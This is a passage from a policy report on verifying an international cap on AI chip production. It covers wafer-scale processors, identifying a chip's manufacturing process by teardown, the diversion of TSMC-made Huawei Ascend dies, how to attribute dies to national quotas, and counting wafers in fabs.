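A manufacturer can also assemble a wafer-sized processor from dies it has already cut and tested. TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging places the dies side by side on a wafer-sized layer of wiring. Tesla used it for the training tile of Dojo, its AI supercomputer. Each tile joins 25 dies of 645 square millimetres each, made on TSMC's 7nm process, and performs about 9 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. TSMC has announced a later version for 2027, SoW-X, which adds HBM beside the logic.

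Under an area cap, the Dojo tile would be treated as an ordinary package with many dies. It contains 16,125 square millimetres of logic and reaches 0.56 TFLOPS per square millimetre, about the same as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The tile would be one unit in a count of packages but 25 in a count of dies. Inspectors at a packaging plant would also have to avoid counting each finished tile as a wafer start, because one 7nm wafer has room for about 79 of these dies, enough for three tiles.

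Tesla could discard bad dies before assembly, so a factory with poor yield would still lose most of its silicon. Cerebras leaves the defects on the wafer and works around them, which would help a party supplied by SMIC much more. Even at 0.36 defects per square centimetre, the higher of the SMIC estimates that match a 30% yield, a wafer-scale chip would have only about 170 defects spread over hundreds of thousands of cores.

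The WSE-2, which TSMC made at 7nm, gives a rough idea of the wafer-scale chip that SMIC could make with its N+2 process. Such a chip would provide 7.5 PFLOPS per wafer. A wafer of 910C dies at a 30% yield provides about 9 PFLOPS, or about 7 after packaging losses. The wafer-scale chip would therefore roughly match the 910C per wafer started, and it would need no HBM, the component China is shortest of. It would suit a party with spare wafers and too little memory, but it would be a poor choice under a cap on good die area, because it would deliver less than a third as much compute per square millimetre as the 910C.

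The Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing has described a 22nm prototype called Zhejiang, which joins 16 small dies with 256 processor cores in total, and a design that could extend to 100 dies. Joining separate dies is closer to Tesla's approach than to Cerebras's. No Chinese company appears to have put a wafer-scale AI processor into volume production by late 2026.

The obstacles are mostly outside lithography. SMIC would have to develop reliable wiring across the scribe lines, as TSMC did with Cerebras, and the chip's designer would need a way to deliver tens of kilowatts to one piece of silicon and cool it without cracking it. Limited memory would also restrict the chip's use. Xie, Shan and Chu calculate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes at least 20 Cerebras systems if users can submit very long texts, and about 40 to handle 256 requests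 at a time.

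## Finding out which process made a chip

Cerebras says that TSMC makes its wafers on a 5nm process, but inspectors could not count on every maker to disclose this. When Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor appeared in late 2025, SMIC had published no roadmap naming the process used to make it, and observers guessed that it was 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2. Under a node-weighted cap, a party that declared its N+3 dies as N+2 could make about a fifth more of them. Inspectors could check the declaration with a teardown, because the process fixes dimensions in the silicon that nobody can alter afterwards.

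### From a phone to a microscope image

A laboratory first has to get chips, preferably several, because the later steps destroy them. It can get a phone processor by buying the phone. Other chips are harder to get, and Chipworks, a Canadian teardown firm, employed two specialists to source them.

X-ray images show how many dies a package contains before anyone opens it. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, a guide by Chipworks engineers Torrance and James, describes memory chips from an iPod that turned out to be two stacked packages of four dies each.

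Technicians usually dissolve a plastic package in acid to reach the die. Some packages hold several dies under a metal lid, which technicians can mill off, according to *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026).

Markings on the package or the die give an early clue. For example, the memory dies in one version of the Kirin 9030 carry Samsung's mark, and Huawei's Kirin 9000s has the code Hi36A0 GFCV120. Markings would be weak evidence in a treaty because the inspected party prints them.

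A photograph of the bare die is harder to fake. Huawei sold two processors with nearly the same name, the Kirin 9000, made on TSMC's N5 process, and the Kirin 9000s, made on SMIC's N+2. TechInsights measured them at 105 and 107 square millimetres, so an inspector who measured only their size could easily confuse them. But their layouts differ, partly because the newer chip uses Huawei's own processor and graphics cores, as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* explains.

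To see the transistors from above, technicians strip off the wiring one layer at a time with chemicals, plasma or polishing, and must keep the surface flat throughout. The Kirin 9030 has 14 wiring layers. Different materials need different treatments, and Torrance and James say a modern laboratory has more than a hundred recipes.

Most of the evidence about the process comes from cross-sections, which are vertical slices through the die. A cut across the fins shows their spacing and shape, the height of the cells and every second layer of wires. A cut along the fins shows the gates and the remaining wire layers.

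A scanning electron microscope is enough for many of these measurements. It sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and builds an image from those that come back. For the finest details, the laboratory uses a transmission electron microscope, which sends the beam through a very thin slice of the chip. The beam also makes each element give off X-rays of particular energies, which the laboratory can use to map the materials.

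This elemental analysis corrected a mistake in SemiAnalysis's study of the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner had aimed a cut at the graphics cores and found what looked like odd logic cells, with three fins in some places and five in others. The elemental map showed that they had cut into a block of memory next to the graphics cores.

Identifying a chip's process can be quick. After 24 hours with the phone containing the Kirin 9000s, TechInsights reported that the chip was made on N+2. Reconstructing how the foundry carried out the process takes longer. TechInsights identified the Kirin 9030's process in December 2025 and published a fuller study of its structure and materials in March 2026. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the full mask set and the patterning method for each layer.

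Inspectors who only wanted to know a chip's process could skip tracing its entire circuit, which is a much larger job. Dick James, who co-wrote the Chipworks guide and later joined TechInsights, explains that each image pixel must cover no more than about a nanometre on a modern chip. At that scale, one layer of the Kirin 9030 would fill about 520,000 of the image tiles he describes. Lining up 567 such tiles took 33 hours on an ordinary processor and 17 minutes on rented cloud computers.

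### Matching the measurements to a process

A laboratory can identify a chip's process from its dimensions only if it can compare them with those of chips made on known processes (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026, *CRESS*). TechInsights has built its reference collection from products on the market, including a bitcoin-mining chip for SMIC's N+1 process, the Kirin 9000s for SMIC's N+2 and an Apple phone processor for TSMC's 3nm process.

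TechInsights had no earlier N+2 chip to compare with the Kirin 9000s, so it identified the process by elimination. Features on the die suggested that SMIC had made the chip. The first measurements showed a process more advanced than SMIC's 14nm but with larger dimensions than 5nm chips. TechInsights then used the gate pitch, fin pitch and spacing of the lowest wires to place it at 7nm. The Kirin 9020 was easier to identify because TechInsights could compare it with the 9000s. Wccftech quotes TechInsights' finding that the 9020 had the same minimum features, wiring stack and critical dimensions as the 9000s, and so was made on N+2.

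The Kirin 9030 matched none of the known processes. TechInsights concluded from the chip's structure and dimensions that it was made on N+3, a scaled-down development of SMIC's 7nm process. TechInsights published this conclusion but made the detailed comparison available only to subscribers. SemiAnalysis published its own measurements in June 2026.

Ahmad and Wagner used their N6 phone chip, a MediaTek Helio G99, as a control. The main dimensions of N6 were already known, so they could use the chip to check the laboratory's methods as well as for comparison. The table compares both chips with N+2, most of whose dimensions were calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. The N6 memory figure is Jones's figure for TSMC's 7nm generation.

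| Measurement | What it helps establish | SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9030 | TSMC N6 control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch, nm | Generation, and how the foundry patterned the fins | not given | 30–32 | 34 |
| Gate pitch, nm | Density | about 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height, nm | Density | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Lowest wires, spacing in nm | Double or quadruple patterning | about 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Second layer of wires, nm | Design style of the process | about 42 | 38 | about 57 |
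| Third layer of wires, nm | Room for wiring between cells | about 42 | 40 | about 40 |
| Densest memory cell, µm² | Density of on-chip memory | about 0.032 | 0.026 (estimate) | 0.027 |

Inspectors would have to look at the whole set of dimensions, because no single one identifies the process. The Kirin's gate pitch of 57 nanometres rules out N+2 and TSMC's N5, which has a pitch of 51, but it is the same as N6's. The cell height differs from N6's by 12 nanometres, which is probably more than the measuring error. The second layer of wires distinguishes the two most clearly, because SMIC uses three of these wires for every two gates, while TSMC uses one per gate on N6. But TSMC has also used the three-to-two ratio, on N7+, the N5 family and its first 3nm process.

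SemiAnalysis also found its evidence for quadruple patterning in the lowest wires, which are only 32.5 nanometres apart and alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres. Quadruple patterning tends to leave this kind of repeating variation because neighbouring lines form in different steps.

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis agree that SMIC made the chip, that the process grew out of SMIC's 7nm generation, and that it is less dense than TSMC's 5nm. They also see the same weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expected significant yield problems from using DUV to pack the wires so tightly. SemiAnalysis found wires packed this tightly.

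The agreement between TechInsights and SemiAnalysis is some evidence that they are right, because they are rivals with separate laboratories, although TechInsights' answer had been public for six months when SemiAnalysis published. SemiAnalysis's measurements also showed that the gates had moved closer together since N+2. This corrected a guess by Tom's Hardware, which had taken TechInsights' phrase "scaled extension" to mean that fin and gate spacing had hardly changed.

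### Where a teardown can mislead

The structures are so small that errors of a nanometre or more are normal. Published sources generally give a fin pitch of 33 nanometres for the short cells in TSMC's 7nm generation, and Ahmad and Wagner measured 34 on the control chip. They measured about 43 for one layer of wires that should be near 40, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse. They warn that their absolute figures for the fins are approximate, since these come from "a handful of cuts".

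Errors of this size have a modest effect on node-weighted area. If the Kirin's true gate pitch and cell height were each a nanometre larger than SemiAnalysis measured, N+3's density would be about 2% lower. A 3% error in both, as large as the error in the control's fin pitch, would change the density by about 6%. That could reverse the density ranking of N+3 and N6, but N5 is 21% denser than N+3, so those two could still be told apart.

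A laboratory's estimate of a process's density can depend on where it cuts the chip. The close-up images of the Kirin's cells cover 563 nanometres of a die roughly 12 millimetres across. Ahmad and Wagner found the same kind of cell in all three types of processor core, but another kind could exist elsewhere on the die. On TSMC's N5, inspectors who cut only through the taller, faster cells would understate the density of the process by a third.

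Measuring a second location on the chip can also change the explanation. In the Kirin's processor cores, the gaps between pairs of fins alternate between 78 and 88 nanometres. Alone, this fitted an unusual scheme in which SMIC printed its starting ridges at two different spacings. The fins in the memory block that the laboratory had hit by accident suggested a simpler scheme, in which SMIC printed a single grid of ridges 128 nanometres apart and divided that spacing by four.

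A cross-section cannot show which kind of light printed a pattern. Ahmad and Wagner distinguish double from quadruple patterning but do not identify any layer of either chip as printed with EUV, although TSMC does use EUV on N6. The case that SMIC did not use EUV rests on the signs of quadruple patterning and on the export bans that have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, which heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* recounts. An agreement that banned EUV would need inspectors in the fab to enforce the ban.

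Dimensions also identify a process better than they identify a foundry. Gate pitch can distinguish SMIC's N+2, at about 63 nanometres, from TSMC's N7, at about 57, even though N+2 is reputedly a close copy of N7, according to heise online. Licensing is a bigger problem. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong reproduces them faithfully, its dies may look the same as SMIC's under a microscope. Inspectors would still give the dies the right weight, but they could not tell which foundry's wafer count to include them in.

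One product name can cover dies from several makers. SemiAnalysis found memory from both Samsung and China's CXMT in the 16-gigabyte version of the Kirin 9030. Huawei's Ascend chips have also used logic dies from more than one maker, including TSMC. A single package can also mix processes, as Huawei's stacked Kirin 9050 Pro appears to do. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes its lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. Inspectors would have to identify the process used for each kind of die in a package.

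Finally, cutting a die destroys the evidence. X-ray imaging could partly avoid this problem. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites an experiment that imaged chips of a 16nm generation at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without cutting them. That resolution is too coarse to show the gaps between the Kirin's lowest wires, which are 8.5 to 11 nanometres. But the Kirin's gates are 57 nanometres apart, and the power wires that mark the edges of its cells are 55 nanometres wide, so X-rays might reveal enough to calculate density.

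Equipment is a serious obstacle because X-ray imaging at about 10 nanometres usually needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, according to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022). The paper's tabletop alternative stops the chip from working but leaves it intact enough for someone else to repeat the measurement.

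### What inspectors would need

A treaty body would need a reference die for every declared process. Commercial laboratories have to wait until a product goes on sale to get one, so they had nothing to compare the first N+3 chip with. Foundries could instead hand over a few dies when they declare a process, taken from wafers that inspectors had watched go through the fab. Foundries would probably object that this exposed trade secrets, but their competitors can already buy such measurements for chips on the market, and Torrance and James note that laws in the US, Japan and the European Union permit reverse engineering of chips for analysis.

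The inspectors, and not the inspected party, should choose which chips to test. Suppose that a share p of a party's dies come from an undeclared, denser process. The chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n dies is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared die, inspectors need to sample 29 dies at random if 10% of the output is undeclared, and 299 if 1% is. The parties would have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* sets a similar goal for its hypothetical agreement, that "not many" of the AI chips at declared sites lack the required features.

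Inspectors could photograph all 299 dies in the sample, sort them by layout, and cut up only a few of each kind to examine under an electron microscope. A design laid out for N+2 does not fit N+3 because the cells differ in size, so a die from another process should usually look different in a photograph. Cutting up only one of each kind would be risky, because N7 and N6 have the same cell dimensions and a maker might use very similar layouts on both.

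The fab is the best place to take many of these samples. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year and propose comparing a few randomly chosen chips with the approved design. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could examine chips partway through production. Both proposals concern built-in control features, but inspection partway through production would also suit process checks. A fab makes the fins and gates first and the lowest wires next, so the dimensions that determine density exist long before the chip is finished. Inspectors would still need samples from data centres, since dies from an undeclared fab would not appear on the declared production line.

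Commercial firms now do most of this work on advanced chips. TechInsights is based in Ottawa. SemiAnalysis's laboratory is in Oregon and took 18 months to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. It already sells teardowns of data centre chips. Universities would have trouble replacing these firms. Karadağ and colleagues describe a widening gap between academic research and modern processes, and say that preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars. They tested 30 published sets of tools and data and could reproduce the key results of only seven. However, the papers behind these sets are about recovering whole circuits, which is much harder than measuring a gate pitch.

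Two North American companies could hardly serve as neutral referees between the United States and China. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List in October 2025, barring it from doing business with Chinese organisations and individuals. TechInsights still published its Kirin 9030 findings two months later. Phones are easy to buy, but most AI accelerators go straight to data centres, so an agreement would have to guarantee inspectors access to the chips.

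Each side could nominate a laboratory and give it dies from the same wafers, without telling it which process the maker had declared. If the two laboratories disagreed, a third could examine spare dies that inspectors had sealed when they took the sample. Before testing any of these dies, all three laboratories should measure the same reference dies from an undisputed process, so that the parties know how much the laboratories' results differ.

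## TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend chips

US export rules bar TSMC from supplying Huawei because TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American equipment, and TSMC says it stopped in mid-September 2020. Yet in October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator with an Ascend 910B and found a compute die made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained millions of these dies through another company. If an agreement had limited silicon at the time, the parties would have had to decide whose allowance the dies counted against, and in which year.

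### How the dies reached Huawei

The orders came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Sophgo had ordered roughly $500 million of wafers, claiming the chips were its own products, and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denies any involvement. According to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, Sophgo says it gave TSMC evidence to support its denial, and Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market.

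Early reports suggested the incident was minor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* relayed an account that TSMC had discovered and refused an attempt to order the 910B through a proxy. That same month, TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of customer chip might have ended up with a restricted company, as it later disclosed in its annual report. TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal (2025). In January 2025, the United States blacklisted Sophgo and BIS issued its foundry rule.

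Estimates of the number of dies then rose. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* cites Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who put the figure at nearly 3 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million. These are all outside estimates, and TSMC's production and shipping records should give a more exact number.

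Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies again a year later, in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. Tom's Hardware had argued earlier that the 910C had no connection to TSMC. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them.

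The US investigation has produced no known penalty. In April 2025, sources told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the maximum for $500 million of wafers would be $1 billion. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee still called that penalty "potential".

Fines of that size for export violations are rare. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, paid $252 million in February 2026 for sending equipment to SMIC. That was the most the law allowed, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for shipping hard drives to Huawei.

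### How much silicon it was

If each die is 666 square millimetres, the area measured from a photograph, 2.9 million dies contain 1.93 billion square millimetres of silicon. That is more than the total area of logic silicon in the chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2026. CSIS's figure of 2 million dies would give 1.33 billion. Tom's Hardware believed that TSMC had made the dies to the original Ascend 910 design, which measures only 456 square millimetres, and 2.9 million of those would give about 1.32 billion. The larger die is more likely, since TechInsights found TSMC's dies in the 910C as well.

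The number of wafers depends on TSMC's yield. A wafer has room for about 78 of these dies. At the published defect density for TSMC's N7 process, about 55% of them would be flawless:

wafers = 2,900,000 / (78 × 0.55) ≈ 68,000

If Huawei could switch off faulty cores in one half of each die, it could use any die with no defects in the other half. The yield would then be 74%, and the order would need about 50,000 wafers.

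Judging by Huawei's sales, SMIC made far fewer dies in the same period. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, so they contained fewer than 800,000 dies from both foundries. SMIC may also have made dies that Huawei stored. SMIC's output grew in 2025, but estimates vary widely. The table uses a 30% yield for SMIC throughout.

| Dies | Good dies, million | Good-die area, million mm² | Finished wafers |
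|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2023–24 | 2.9 | 1,930 | 50,000–68,000 |
| SMIC, 2025, from Morgan Stanley's wafer estimate | 2.0 | 1,310 | 84,000 |
| SMIC, 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast | about 2.5 | 1,670 | 107,000 |
| TSMC's 2.9 million dies, if SMIC had made them | 2.9 | 1,930 | 124,000 |

By Morgan Stanley's estimate, TSMC's dies equalled about a year and a half of SMIC's Ascend production at its 2025 rate. US officials' estimate of 2025 production was much lower. They thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China. Even if all of those were 910Cs, which have two dies each, they would need only 400,000 dies. SemiAnalysis considers the officials' estimate far too low.

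### Whose allowance the dies would use

The foundry doesn't affect the dies' raw area, and it changes their node-weighted area little because TSMC's N7 and SMIC's N+2 have similar densities. With TSMC's N5 as the reference, the 2.9 million dies, at 666 square millimetres each, come to 1.27 billion node-weighted square millimetres if TSMC made them on N7. The same area on N+2 would come to 1.31 billion, or 1.10 billion if the low estimate of N+2's density is right.

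The parties would still have to decide whether to charge chips to the place of fabrication, the designer's home state, or the state where the chips end up. The table applies each rule to the diverted dies and to two groups of Nvidia chips from the House committee's April report. The first group is H200s, which Beijing has approved for purchase and more than 400,000 of which could reach Chinese companies. The second is about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is reportedly using through the cloud provider Aolani. The table assumes that TSMC made all of these chips in Taiwan.

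| Silicon | Logic area, million mm² | By place of fabrication | By designer | By holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million Ascend dies | 1,930 | Taiwan | China | China |
| 400,000 H200s sold to Chinese firms | 326 | Taiwan | United States | China |
| 36,000 B200s used by ByteDance | 58 | Taiwan | United States | Malaysia |

*Place of fabrication* is the easiest rule to apply, because every wafer is in one known factory when inspectors count it. But it would have attributed Huawei's dies to Taiwan and left China's quota untouched. A party could then import silicon freely while its rival's manufacturers used up their quota. The rule would also attribute most of Nvidia's output to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The United States and China would have to agree in the text on whose quota covers TSMC's Taiwanese factories, and neither could easily accept the other's position.

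Counting the dies against the *designer's* country gives a better result in the Sophgo case. TSMC believed it was making the dies for one Chinese company when they were going to another, so they would have counted against China either way. A deception that defeats export controls on a single company need not affect a count kept by country. Deception could still matter if the limit covered only AI chips, because the customer could misdescribe the design.

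The designer rule fails if the intermediary is registered in a third country. In June 2026 two US senators, Jim Banks and Andy Kim, warned BIS that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could order custom chips from TSMC. The November 2026 rule uses the location of the ultimate parent, which works for declared subsidiaries but not for a front company that hides its owner. The designer rule also attributes H200s to the United States even after Chinese companies have them and the United States can no longer control them.

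Most people would want to limit the compute each side can use. Charging the *holder* comes closest to doing that, but it is also the hardest rule to verify. TSMC said in its annual report, quoted by Taipei Times (2025), that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final users of its chips. TSMC has a legal interest in saying so, but the dies did pass through Sophgo to Huawei without TSMC stopping them. The rule would also miss rented chips unless the agreement counted remote use. For example, China's account would not include the B200s in Malaysia, because ByteDance does not hold them.

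If a wafer cap counted the wafers used to make China's imported dies, the dies bought from TSMC would count as 50,000 to 68,000 wafers, while the same dies from SMIC would count as 124,000. A wafer cap would therefore reward a party for buying from the foundry with the better yield. A cap on good-die area would count the same amount for either foundry.

A workable compromise would count each die's area against the state where the fab is located until another party accepted the die onto its own account. Had this rule applied when TSMC's dies went to Sophgo, either China would have accepted 1.93 billion square millimetres of die area or that area would have stayed on the account of TSMC's side. TSMC's government would then have had a strong reason to ask who was buying. Smuggled dies would remain on the exporter's account, so the total would be right even if the division between the parties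 was wrong.

### Dies made in one year and used in another

Huawei kept the dies in a die bank and built chips as memory and packaging capacity became available. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded production.

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the 2024 chips were all 910Bs, they contained about 340 million square millimetres of logic, compared with about 970 million in the 2025 chips. Because roughly 25% of 910Cs fail in packaging, Huawei needed about 2.4 million dies for the two years combined. TSMC's dies alone could have met that need with half a million left over, but Huawei also used dies from SMIC. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies within nine months.

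A cap on yearly production and a cap on installed chips would therefore have given opposite results for Huawei. In 2023 and 2024, a production count would have included 1.93 billion square millimetres of dies from TSMC, far more than the die area in the chips Huawei was shipping. A production cap that took effect on 1 January 2025 would have counted none of TSMC's dies, because TSMC had already stopped making them. Huawei could have built hundreds of thousands of 910Cs from its stockpile while SMIC used its full allowance for new dies. A cap on installed chips would have counted the stockpiled dies only when the 910Cs built from them entered service.

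An agreement could deal with this by keeping an account of each party's stock:

closing stock = opening stock + dies made + dies received − dies packaged − dies sent abroad − dies destroyed

The parties would have to declare the stocks they held when the agreement began, and could count them against the allowances for the first few years. An undeclared stock would be easy to hide, because all 2.9 million dies would weigh about three and a half tonnes without their trays, and a die in storage uses no electricity and gives off no heat.

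A long negotiation would also give both sides time to stockpile. When BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, companies had until the end of that month to comply. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China before the deadline, enough for about 875,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Purchases before the announcement were large too, because news of the plan had leaked months earlier. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to stockpile by agreeing early on a cut-off date and counting everything made after it, even if the treaty took effect much later.

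Stockpiled dies can't provide compute until their owner has the memory to go with them. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) meant that Huawei could not have turned its whole stockpile into chips at once. But if the shortage eased, anyone with a large stockpile could expand their computing power within a few months without starting any new wafers.

### Whether Chinese companies still use TSMC

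TechInsights attributed the TSMC-made Ascend dies it found in 2025 to old stock, which fits both the size of the stockpile and SemiAnalysis's estimate of when it would run out. The finding does not show that TSMC resumed making the dies. TSMC's wafer records could show whether it did, but a teardown cannot, because a die's layout identifies its design and usually its foundry, but not the month it was made.

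The main evidence that Huawei still had access to TSMC concerns chips other than Ascend. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis said it believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make the switches that connect its AI processors, and was stockpiling them. It also believed that TSMC had made Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on a 5nm process. These are one firm's conclusions, and TSMC says it does not supply Huawei. If SemiAnalysis is right, the orders helped Huawei's AI programme indirectly by leaving more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies. A cap on AI chips alone would not count these switches and server processors, but a cap on all advanced logic would.

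The House committee's April report adds that TSMC has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. This suggests that Sophgo was not the only suspicious customer, but also that TSMC was screening its orders more strictly. The report also says that TSMC faces disputes over how to classify some Chinese AI chips, including the S60, designed by Enflame. In its August letter, the committee wrote that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect.

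Other warnings were about gaps in the law more than known shipments. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule had lost its force in May 2025. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing that month. After that, a front company in Singapore or Malaysia might have been able to repeat Sophgo's scheme. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to either country, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

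Chinese designers also had lawful access to TSMC throughout this period. Xiaomi and Oppo, for example, had TSMC make their phone processors, which SemiAnalysis thinks reduced the pressure on SMIC to make phone chips. That access narrowed abruptly in November 2026. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that TSMC halted deliveries after the new rule because foundries could no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. The pause reportedly threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, including some made on the decade-old 16nm and 14nm processes.

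## What monitoring a factory can and cannot show

TSMC's production records would have shown an inspector exactly how many dies it made for Sophgo, but not that the dies were going to Huawei. Inspectors with full access to a fab could count its wafers almost perfectly. Without access, analysts know TSMC's output to within about 20% and disagree about SMIC's by a factor of two or more. To estimate AI compute, both would still have to work out which wafers carried AI chips and how many of those chips worked.

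### Counting wafers with access

A wafer is a single solid object, so inspectors can count wafers exactly, whereas nuclear inspectors have to weigh uranium and allow for measurement error. The basic check is a balance over a period such as a month:

blank wafers received = finished wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in stocks + wafers unaccounted for

Stocks include unopened blanks, wafers in process and finished wafers that have not yet left. Suppose a fab receives 20,000 blanks in a month, ships 18,500 finished wafers, scraps 900 and adds 500 to its stocks. The remaining 100 wafers are missing. They are only 0.5% of the blanks received, but if they carried dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would be enough for about 880 working accelerators at a die yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%. The same loss every month would come to more than 10,000 accelerators a year.

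Wafers in process are the hardest part of the balance to count. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, a plant that starts 20,000 a month has about 60,000 in process at any time. A 1% error in counting them would be 600 wafers, six times the number missing in the example.

The fab's own records make that count manageable. Fabs move wafers in lots, usually of up to 25 in a sealed carrier, and software logs each machine a lot passes through. Inspectors could pick lots at random from the log, find the carriers and read the serial numbers on the wafers. The log also shows which process a lot is going through, since an N+3 wafer needs many more lithography steps than a 28nm one. Inspectors could also compare the total exposures in the lot records with the counters on the lithography machines, so an operator hiding lots would have to falsify both.

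Inspectors need to count test wafers separately. Fabs run these plain wafers through their machines to check the equipment, then strip, polish and reuse them, so one wafer could count as several wafer starts. Inspectors also need to check scrap, because a fab could report good wafers as broken. A whole wafer weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors could weigh the fragments to estimate how many wafers they came from.

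Cameras can track wafer carriers and monitor the exits, but they can't show what circuit is on a wafer. For data centres, Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitoring every gate that chips could pass through. This method, used under the START nuclear arms treaty, would also suit a fab.

After the wafers leave the factory, inspectors need a chain of custody, a record of who holds each item at each stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits from fabs to data centres and holding the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip. It argues that auditors need not check every chip, because a data centre capable of training a frontier model needs a great many. That is a good argument for catching one large diversion, but a cap on total silicon needs stricter auditing, since many small losses can add up to a breach.

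Scher and Thiergart also rate how feasible various measures would be and how long each would take to design and introduce:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits in fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images to detect the construction of fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Intelligence gathering to find unregistered chip plants | High | Under 1 year |
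| Tracking raw materials and machine parts | Medium | 1–3 years |

Scher and Thiergart rate a measure "High" if they know of no major technical obstacle to it, and "Medium" if it needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The ratings assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

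The high rating for fab inspections is believable, because counting wafers requires no new technology and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Getting access is harder, because the lot records that make a count reliable also contain details of the manufacturing process, which foundries guard closely.

Tracking materials would add little by itself. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI. For example, chips for phones and cars start from much the same blank wafers. Barnett and colleagues suggest restricting the supply of wafers to advanced fabs, but a supplier's sales figures would not show which process the buyer used the wafers for.

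Of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten, three include fab inspections and six include tracking of chip production. The two that cap production also track it, but neither lists fab inspections as a separate measure.

### Estimating TSMC's wafers from its revenue

TSMC publishes its wafer revenue each quarter for each family of processes. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate how many wafers TSMC sold. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 would give between 364,000 and 471,000.

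SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 wafers for that quarter. Epoch AI's estimates were 4% to 13% higher in each quarter of 2025 and about 8% higher for the whole year (1.28 million wafers versus 1.19 million). Epoch AI suggests that the gap may arise because it assumes a fixed price, while the real average varies with the mix of customers and 3nm variants. SemiAnalysis's total implies an average price of about $21,600 per wafer, which is within Epoch AI's range.

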